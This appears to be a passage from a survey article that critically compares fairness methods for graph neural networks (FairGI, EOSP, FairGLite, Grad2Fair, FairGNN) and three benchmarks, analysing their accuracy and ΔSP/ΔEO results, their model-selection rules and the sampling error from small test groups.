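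| | FairGI | 74.1 ± 0.1 | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |

FairGI has a smaller ΔEO than FairGNN on Pokec-n and Credit, as expected from its design. On NBA, the average ΔEO of 0.6 points is suspiciously low and suggests that test results influenced the choice of models. A quarter of that graph contains only about 13 overseas players with high salaries, so even a predictor with equal true positive rates would typically show a ΔEO of about 11 points by chance. Zhan and colleagues kept the number of known attributes fixed on each graph, so their results do not show how FairGI would perform with fewer.

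### Penalising only the known nodes

Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*, avoid estimation altogether. Their method, EOSP, assumes that every labelled training node also has a known A, and adds

α · |difference in mean score among nodes with Y = 1| + β · |difference in mean score among all nodes|

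to the model's loss, where both differences are between the real groups' labelled training nodes. With known attributes, these two terms equal FairGI's covariance penalties up to a factor that depends on group sizes. EOSP has no discriminator and added less than a second to the training time of a GCN on German.

The penalty uses correct sensitive attributes, but only for a few nodes. In the German, Bail and NBA datasets, only 100 training nodes had both labels and known attributes, so a model could equalise the groups' mean scores on those nodes without doing so on others. FairGNN uses many more nodes, but their attributes contain errors.

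Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues added EOSP to seven models on five graphs. The next table gives the results for a GCN before and after adding the penalty. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on positive and negative labels, so a constant predictor scores 50%.

| Dataset | Known attributes in training | Balanced accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100 | 59.7 → 60.0 | 5.6 → 2.0 | 5.4 → 1.9 |
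| Bail | 100 | 91.1 → 91.9 | 7.2 → 6.9 | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Credit | 6,000 | 64.2 → 64.3 | 9.6 → 1.5 | 8.4 → 1.5 |
| NBA | 100 | 65.5 → 67.9 | 7.2 → 8.5 | 15.3 → 14.9 |
| Pokec-n | 500 | 64.7 → 66.3 | 1.9 → 1.5 | 2.4 → 2.2 |

Across all seven models, ΔSP fell in 31 of the 35 comparisons and ΔEO in 28. The clearest improvement was on Credit, where both gaps fell for every model and ΔSP fell by about 5 points on average. Credit also had by far the most known attributes. On the other datasets, the changes were often smaller than the variation between runs, and some gaps grew. On German, the penalty raised SAGE's ΔSP from 7.0 to 11.6 points. A longer search for the weights reduced it to 8.4, which was still higher than without the penalty.

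On Bail, a parity gap of nearly 7 points remained. This is close to the 6 or so points expected if a model this accurate satisfied separation, but the reported metrics do not include false positive rates, which are needed to confirm that it does.

The comparison favours EOSP because its weights were the best of 15 combinations for each model, while the versions without it kept fixed settings. The weights and training epoch were also chosen using ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation set, and computing these requires real sensitive attributes. The validation set contains a quarter of the nodes, about 4,700 people on Bail, so the method needed many more known attributes than the 100 the penalty used in training.

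Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues also varied the share of NBA players with known sensitive attributes between 20% and 50%. ΔSP was lowest at 50% (0.16 points), ΔEO was lowest at 30% (1.57 points), and balanced accuracy was highest at 20%. The number of class labels rose with the number of known attributes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The test set had about 100 players, and at that size a predictor that satisfied independence would typically show a parity gap of about 9 points by chance.

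### Weighting estimates by confidence

FairGLite also estimates missing sensitive attributes, but gives uncertain estimates less weight. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, train an attention-based network on the known attributes and use it to assign the remaining nodes to groups. They multiply each component of h by a learned mask, then penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between the estimated groups and the covariance between h and the estimated attribute. They weight each node in proportion to the estimator's confidence. A further loss keeps enough information in h to reconstruct the edges. The mask changes h but not the input data.

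The weighting helps only modestly. Suppose the estimator is 95% confident about half of the nodes and 65% confident about the rest, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. If the groups are equal in size and the errors are unrelated to h, the measured gap is 60% of the true gap without weighting and about 66% with it. Weighting also gives less protection to people with many friends in the other group, because their estimates tend to be the least certain.

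Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between two groups' mean predictions. Like FairProp's bound, it includes the spread within each group. It has no term for errors in the estimated attributes, although estimating them is the difficult step in this setting.

In the main experiments, they hid A for 40% of the training and validation nodes.

| Dataset | GCN accuracy | GCN ΔSP | FairGNN accuracy | FairGNN ΔSP | FairGLite accuracy | FairGLite ΔSP |
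|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.1 | 11.7 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 74.3 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 69.9 | 7.5 | 68.9 | 3.8 | 67.1 | 3.1 |
| Pokec-n | 68.9 | 8.4 | 67.5 | 3.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |
| NBA | 66.8 | 6.3 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 72.3 | 3.2 |

FairGLite's penalties target independence, but its ΔEO was also about 3 points on every graph, compared with 6 to 10 for the GCN. Its advantage over FairGNN is clear on Credit, but on the other graphs it is within the variation between runs. On Pokec-z, FairGKD, which does not use A in training, had a slightly smaller ΔSP than FairGLite, at 2.9 points.

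Data splits and tuning appear to matter more than the number of known sensitive attributes, which does not explain the differences between papers. FairGNN's gap on Pokec-z was 3.8 points here, with most attributes known, but only 0.9 in Dai and Wang's experiments, with 200 known. On Credit, it was 12.3 points here and 3.9 in the FairGI comparison, with 500 known.

Wang and colleagues point out that disadvantaged people may withhold their group membership more often because they fear discrimination. Their experiments do not test this case because they hide attributes at random. If most of a group's known members were unusually well connected, for example, an estimator trained on them could make more errors for the rest of the group.

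### Training without sensitive attributes

Some methods train without real sensitive attributes. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents Fairwos, which learns substitute attributes from the features and edges. For each node, Fairwos then searches the real data for counterfactuals, meaning similar nodes with the same label but a different substitute attribute, and moves their representations closer to that node's. *One Fits All* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FairINV, which uses no counterfactuals. It divides the nodes into groups on which the model behaves as differently as possible, then penalises differences in loss between those groups.

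Grad2Fair changes only the weights of nodes in the task loss. It works in two stages.

1. Train a temporary model on the nodes it classifies with the most confidence, which is meant to amplify its bias.
2. Find the training nodes this model misclassifies, and measure how strongly each one's loss responds to a small change in its features. Train a new model from scratch, giving misclassified nodes with stronger responses more weight.

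The weight is 1 + λk for a misclassified node and 1 for every other node, where k is the size of the response, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method assumes that these responses differ between demographic groups. *Grad2Fair* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the parity gap and the difference in average response across seven synthetic graphs. The two groups' responses barely overlap on German but overlap completely on Pokec-z, where they therefore contain little information about A. For a GCN on Pokec-z, the first stage widened the difference in average response only slightly.

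The theory shows that a small training step on the weighted loss narrows the difference in average loss between nodes that fit the model's shortcuts and nodes that do not. This does not establish independence or separation, and the two sets of nodes need not be the groups defined by A. The proof also assumes that the step favours the nodes that do not fit the shortcuts, which is most of what it is meant to prove.

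Even equal losses would not guarantee independence or separation. Suppose each group has 100 people, half with positive labels, and a model makes ten errors in each group. If all ten are false positives in the first group and false negatives in the second, the model predicts positive for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, which violates independence. The true positive rates are 100% and 80%, and the false positive rates are 20% and 0%, which violates separation.

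The experiments measured ΔSP and ΔEO. The next table compares ordinary graph networks with Grad2Fair; GIN is a network that sums over neighbours.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 0.4 | 9.4 ± 0.2 |
| Credit, GCN with Grad2Fair | 75.0 ± 2.7 | 4.7 ± 4.6 | 3.6 ± 4.0 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6 ± 0.5 | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| Credit, GIN with Grad2Fair | 74.8 ± 1.3 | 4.9 ± 3.3 | 2.5 ± 2.5 |
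| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3 ± 1.0 | 3.6 ± 1.0 | 4.8 ± 0.9 |
| Pokec-z, GIN with Grad2Fair | 66.7 ± 2.3 | 1.6 ± 1.2 | 1.7 ± 1.5 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 2.8 ± 0.8 | 4.1 ± 0.9 |
| Pokec-n, GCN with Grad2Fair | 67.2 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.9 |

Both gaps fell in all four comparisons, but on Credit the variation between runs was almost as large as the remaining gaps, so a designer without access to the sensitive attribute A could not tell whether a particular run had produced a fair model. Fairwos did less well in the same tests. With a GCN, its ΔSP was 10.5 points on Credit and 8.7 on Pokec-z, compared with 8.2 for the plain network on Pokec-z.

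The results also depend indirectly on sensitive attributes. The Credit and Pokec-n figures come from a version without the first stage, because tests showed that dropping it could improve fairness. Those tests required A. The search for the other settings covered 520 combinations for each learning rate, and choosing among them by fairness would also require A.

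## Independent comparisons of fair graph learners

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own method and chose the settings of its competitors. Two benchmarks from 2024 compare existing methods instead. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten fair learners on seven graphs. Qian and colleagues tested only FairGNN and NIFTY, but they also examined the standard datasets and built new ones. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) compared seven fair learners on nine graphs, using four types of graph network.

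| Benchmark | Rule for choosing the model | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Smallest validation gaps among epochs with good accuracy, AUC and F1 | 5 random seeds |
| Dong and colleagues | Lowest validation loss | 3 runs |
| Sasaki | Best accuracy, best F1 or a mix of accuracy and fairness, compared separately | 5 data splits |

All three benchmarks tuned each method's other settings by searching over a range of values. FairGNN is the only method they include that pursues group fairness through penalties alone and leaves the data unchanged, so the benchmarks do not test EqGNN or EAGNN. They report ΔSP and ΔEO but not false positive rates, so they do not test separation directly.

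### FairGNN on the standard graphs

The next table shows how the results change from a plain GCN to FairGNN. The last column uses the accuracy rule and smaller versions of the Pokec graphs, with about 6,000 and 8,000 users.

| Graph | Measure | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 69.4 → 66.0 | 66.0 → 66.4 | 68.6 → 68.1 |
| | ΔSP | 4.8 → 2.4 | 10.4 → 2.1 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
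| | ΔEO | 5.1 → 2.2 | 9.0 → 0.3 | 9.1 → 4.4 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 70.2 → 65.7 | 68.1 → 66.8 | 66.5 → 66.6 |
| | ΔSP | 7.8 → 5.8 | 14.7 → 8.1 | 7.9 → 4.5 |
| | ΔEO | 11.6 → 7.6 | 17.2 → 9.8 | 12.9 → 8.5 |
| German | Accuracy | 71.5 → 69.8 | 66.9 → 67.3 | – |
| | ΔSP | 36.7 → 1.8 | 32.4 → 14.2 | – |
| | ΔEO | 28.8 → 2.0 | 23.4 → 9.3 | – |
| Credit | Accuracy | 73.6 → 73.4 | 76.4 → 79.9 | 78.2 → 78.3 |
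| | ΔSP | 11.5 → 4.4 | 20.6 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| | ΔEO | 9.6 → 3.0 | 19.2 → 1.6 | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Bail | Accuracy | 84.5 → 84.5 | 86.7 → 90.8 | 91.3 → 91.2 |
| | ΔSP | 7.4 → 7.3 | 8.5 → 7.5 | 8.3 → 7.3 |
| | ΔEO | 4.3 → 4.3 | 6.9 → 3.6 | 2.7 → 1.5 |

FairGNN reduced both gaps on the Pokec graphs in all three benchmarks, but by less than in Dai and Wang's own tests, where ΔSP on Pokec-z fell to 0.9 points. On Bail, it hardly changed ΔSP, leaving it at 7 points. That is close to the roughly 6 points that an accurate model satisfying separation would have on Bail, but FairGNN's penalties are designed to reduce ΔSP to zero.

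Judging by its accuracy and F1, FairGNN identified only about 2% of the bad credit risks on the German dataset, so its low gaps in the first column come from a nearly constant predictor.

The three results for Credit differ even for the plain GCN, whose parity gap ranges from 3.8 to 20.6 points. The graphs also differ, as Qian and colleagues count 1.4 million edges and Dong and colleagues count 200,526. The rule for choosing the model matters too. Sasaki picked the most accurate model and got a GCN about as accurate as a constant predictor, so FairGNN had little gap to remove.

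FairGNN's Credit result from Dong and colleagues is unreliable. They report an accuracy of 79.9 ± 14.1% over three runs, which would require at least one run with an accuracy of 88% or more. No other method in their benchmark reaches an average of 80% on this graph. The ΔSP of 2.5 ± 5.6 points is impossible for an average of absolute gaps, because the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers can be at most 1.73 times their mean. FairGNN's ΔEO of 0.3 ± 1.1 on Pokec-z has the same problem. Perhaps they averaged signed differences and dropped the sign afterwards. If so, runs that favoured different groups would cancel out, and the reported gaps would be too small.

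Dong and colleagues recommend two other methods, FairWalk and CrossWalk, to people who care mainly about small gaps. Both learn from random walks along the edges and ignore node features. Their AUC on German and Credit was 51 to 56%, barely better than chance.

The new graphs from Sasaki contain people listed in the knowledge bases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, with edges for relationships such as parent and child. The task is to predict a person's type of occupation, and A is nationality (Western or non-Western) in YAGO and DBpedia and gender in Wikidata. YAGO is a good test because its groups have nearly equal base rates, 47% and 49%, so independence and separation hardly conflict. On YAGO, the GCN's ΔSP was 24.4 points and its ΔEO was 33.3. FairGNN lowered them to 18.8 and 27.5, but accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.5%, and ΔSP varied by about 7 points between runs.

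The other two graphs provide little evidence about FairGNN. On Wikidata, it had a ΔSP of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 66.5%, below the 66.8% that a constant predictor would reach. On DBpedia, every method in the main comparison was less accurate than a constant predictor.

### Graphs built from features

The edges in the German, Credit and Bail datasets link people with similar features, so they largely repeat information already in the features. German's edges are also almost useless for finding people with the same label. Adding up the edge types that Qian and colleagues list shows that 59% of German's edges join two people with the same label, compared with 58% under random pairing. The corresponding figures are 74% and 66% for Credit, and 78% and 53% for Bail. The same list implies that 80% of German's edges join people of the same gender, which supports the higher of the two conflicting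 figures for its gender homophily.

Qian and colleagues compared a GCN with a perceptron that ignores the edges.

| Graph | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Perceptron | 71.4 ± 1.4 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 3.3 ± 3.2 |
| | GCN | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 28.8 ± 9.5 |
| Credit | Perceptron | 76.9 ± 1.9 | 2.3 ± 4.5 | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| | GCN | 73.6 ± 0.8 | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 9.6 ± 1.6 |
| Bail | Perceptron | 88.1 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 0.3 |
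| | GCN | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 0.9 | 4.3 ± 1.0 |

They conclude that the perceptron is at least as accurate and clearly fairer, which raises doubts about whether these datasets need a graph learner. The accuracy claim is well supported. On Credit, the perceptron also ranked people better, with an AUC of 71.4% against 67.6%.

The claim about fairness is much less well supported. On Credit, the published figures are consistent with a perceptron that gave everyone the same prediction in four of its five runs. Those four runs would each have an accuracy of 77.9%, an F1 of 87.6%, and ΔSP and ΔEO of zero. If the fifth run had an accuracy of 73.0%, an F1 of 81.3%, a ΔSP of 11.3 points and a ΔEO of 8.9 points, the means and standard deviations would match the published ones almost exactly. The only informative run would then be about as accurate and as unfair as the GCN, so the comparison would give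 no evidence that the edges add bias.

On German, accuracy and F1 imply that the perceptron identified about 16% of bad risks and the GCN about 48%. A model that classifies nearly everyone as a good risk can't have as large a gap between groups, so the difference in ΔSP between the two models exaggerates the effect of the edges. Bail allows a better comparison, but ΔEO is the same for both models there. A perceptron this accurate would have a ΔSP of about 5 points if it satisfied separation, so its ΔSP of 0.8 does not make it fairer by that standard.

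These graphs are therefore poor evidence for claims that social networks make predictions unfair. A difference in results between a GCN and a perceptron on these graphs measures the effect of averaging over similar people, who may have no social connection. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) still tests on all three.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new method but also compares older fair graph learners with methods for tables. One of the methods for tables, reweighting, gives each training example a weight that removes the association between A and Y. Averaged over the paper's datasets, reweighting and FairGNN both had a ΔSP of 5.2 points, with accuracies of 70.3% and 68.0%. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, reweighting had an accuracy of 69.0% and a ΔSP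 of 11.3 points, compared with 66.9% and 13.0 points for FairGNN. The differences are within the reported variation, but they don't suggest that FairGNN gains anything from the edges.

### Graphs designed to be informative

Qian and colleagues built seven graphs in which the edges improve accuracy and increase bias. Two are synthetic (Syn-1 and Syn-2), three are altered versions of the old graphs (New German, New Credit and New Bail), and two come from Twitter (Sport and Occupation). The next table gives accuracy followed by ΔSP. The last column is the parity gap of a perfect predictor, calculated from their group counts.

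| Graph | Perceptron | GCN | FairGNN | Difference in base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 1 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 12 |
| New German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 7 |
| New Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 6 |
| New Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 7 |
| Sport | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 86 |
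| Occupation | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 34 |

The clearest success for a fairness penalty in any of the benchmarks is on Syn-1, where FairGNN kept most of the accuracy that the edges add and removed most of the parity gap. ΔEO also fell, from 10.4 to 2.9 points. Independence and separation do not conflict here because the base rates are almost equal.

On Syn-2, FairGNN came close to independence but not to separation. Its ΔSP was 1.2 points and its ΔEO 1.8, and its accuracy and F1 imply a true positive rate of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 36%. At those rates, if ΔSP and ΔEO were both zero, the groups' false positive rates would have to differ by about 12 points because their base rates differ.

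Qian and colleagues made the three altered graphs by deleting some edges between nodes with certain combinations of group and label. In New German and New Bail, they also added edges between people with the same label. These changes used the labels of test nodes too, so the edges contain information about those labels that a real lender would not have. The higher accuracy on these graphs is therefore weak evidence about the value of graph learning in lending.

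In Sport, the model predicts whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, and A is race. The base rates in the two groups are 92% and 7%. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, any predictor that satisfied independence would have group error rates that sum to at least 86 points, an average of at least 43%. Almost all of FairGNN's ΔSP of 78.5 points therefore comes from predicting the sport correctly, so it doesn't indicate a weak penalty.

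### How the choice of model changes the verdict

Training produces many versions of a fair learner, and the rule for choosing one can matter as much as the method. Qian and colleagues found three rules in existing code. FairGNN's code selects the epoch with the smallest fairness gaps among those that meet minimum values for accuracy and AUC. NIFTY's code selects the epoch with the lowest validation loss. When Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods in the NIFTY paper, they chose FairGNN's model by the highest AUC, so the two models were not selected by the same rule.

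On NBA, FairGNN had the same accuracy, 69.0%, under the first two rules, but its ΔEO was 1.0 points under the first and 16.3 under the second. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 71 players, which would include about nine highly paid players from overseas. One or two changed predictions could account for the difference in ΔEO.

Qian and colleagues therefore propose a shared rule that selects the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are each close to their best values. They describe thresholds from 95% down to 90% of the best, but the printed procedure never stops early, so in effect it applies only the 90% threshold. When most labels are positive, a model that predicts the positive label for everyone can meet this threshold, since its scores may still rank people well. This would explain the perceptron's results on Credit.

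The decision threshold causes this problem more generally. Suppose the two groups' scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.5 apart. A cut-off midway between the means gives positive rates of 60% and 40%. Lowering it by 2 gives 99% and 96%. The parity gap falls from 20 percentage points to 3, although the scores have not changed. A fair comparison would measure the gaps of different methods at the same overall positive rate.

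Sasaki compared 96 combinations of method, network and stopping rule, and measured how much each choice contributed to the variation in results. On Credit and Bail, the stopping rule accounted for 38% of the variation in ΔSP and 49% of that in ΔEO, while the method accounted for 55% and 12%, respectively. On the Pokec graphs, the method accounted for the most variation, and the stopping rule accounted for 15% of the variation in ΔSP and 30% of that in ΔEO.

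The length of training can matter too. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) repeated the tests of Graphair, a method that alters the graph. Its results matched the original on NBA, but on Pokec the fairness gaps were smaller and accuracy was lower. This may be because the replication trained for 10,000 epochs, as Graphair's developers advised, instead of the published 500.

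The penalty weight λ raises a similar difficulty. Selecting λ by validation loss, as Dong and colleagues did, does not reward fairness if the loss covers only the task. If the loss also includes a non-negative penalty, its lowest achievable value cannot fall as λ increases, so the rule tends to choose a weak penalty.

Results for a single λ can also leave a comparison undecided. If one method has an accuracy of 72% and a gap of 5 points, and another has 70% and 2 points, neither is better on both measures. A trade-off curve would show whether the first method could reach a 2-point gap with accuracy above 70%. Dong and colleagues plot such a curve for FairGNN on Credit, but their main tables use one setting per method. Sasaki counted the settings that no other setting beats on all five measures. FairGNN had five of these and the plain networks none on the smaller Pokec-n graph, but on the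 full-size version FairGNN had three and the plain networks eight.

A single score that combines accuracy and fairness avoids the trade-off curve by fixing how much each counts. Sasaki's mixed stopping rule adds accuracy and F1 and subtracts half of each fairness gap, so one point of accuracy counts as much as two points of ΔSP. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues rank methods by their distance from perfect accuracy with zero ΔSP. For a model with 70% accuracy and a ΔSP of 5 points, one point of accuracy then counts as much as about six points of ΔSP. The two scores could therefore rank the same methods differently.

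### Random seeds and small test groups

A single run can be misleading even with fixed data and settings. Qian and colleagues compared selection rules, apparently using single runs, and found that FairGNN's ΔSP on Pokec-z was between 0.8 and 1.3 points, close to Dai and Wang's 0.9. When they averaged over five seeds, it was 2.4 ± 1.5. On New Credit, FairGNN's ΔSP was 6.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

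More seeds do not remove the error that comes from a small test set. If both groups have a true positive rate of p, and the test set contains n₀ and n₁ people with Y = 1, the standard error of the difference between the measured rates is

√(p(1 − p)/n₀ + p(1 − p)/n₁).

With p = 0.8 and 50 such people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/50 + 0.16/50) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. ΔEO is the absolute difference, so even if the true gap is zero, chance alone produces an average ΔEO of about 6.4 points, and about one test set in twenty would have a gap above 15.7 points.

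| People with Y = 1 in each group | Standard error | Average ΔEO by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

In the German credit dataset, a test set with a quarter of the people contains about 50 women and 125 men with good credit. With groups this small, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points between them.

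Even in the full-size version of Pokec-n used by Sasaki, only 6,299 of the 66,569 users have both a label and a known region. A fifth of them would include about 104 people with Y = 1 in the smaller group and 254 in the larger, and the average gap due to chance alone would be nearly 4 points. FairGNN's ΔEO of 6.2 on this graph, compared with 5.5 for the GCN, is therefore no evidence that the penalty made the model less fair.

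Averaging over many data splits makes the average more stable but does not bring it to zero, because each split contributes a positive number. Runs that differ only in their seed use the same test nodes and share much of their error. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than these figures suggest, because the same chance differences between the groups affect both.

### From training nodes to other nodes

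A penalty acts on the training nodes, but the main tables of the three benchmarks report gaps only for test nodes. FairGNN's remaining gap on Bail could therefore mean that the penalty failed to close the gap on the training nodes, or that it closed the gap there but the improvement did not generalize to the test nodes.

Sampling error gives a rough idea of the second risk. Suppose a model has equal true positive rates in the whole population, but its training set contains only 50 people with Y = 1 in each group. The training nodes will typically show a gap of about 6 points by chance. If the penalty removes this gap by changing how the model treats each group, it can create a gap of similar size in the population, in the opposite direction. With 5,000 such people per group, the gap would typically be less than a point.

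A model that achieves independence on one graph may also lose it on a new graph with different base rates. In the earlier loan example, the base rates were 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. The lender achieved independence by approving 56% of each group, with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in the first group and 98% and 38% in the second. If the same true and false positive rates applied to a new population in which half of each group would repay, the unchanged model would approve 50% of the first group and 68% of the second, a parity gap of 18 points.

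Separation would still hold after this change as long as the model's inputs had the same distribution as before among people with the same A and Y. A lender with rates of 80% and 20% in both groups would then keep those rates. On a graph, the inputs include information about each person's neighbours, so a change in homophily could also break separation.

Sasaki lists one method designed for such shifts, FatraGNN, but does not test it. FatraGNN generates many strongly biased graphs and trains the model to keep each group's representations on these graphs close to the same group's representations on the training graph.
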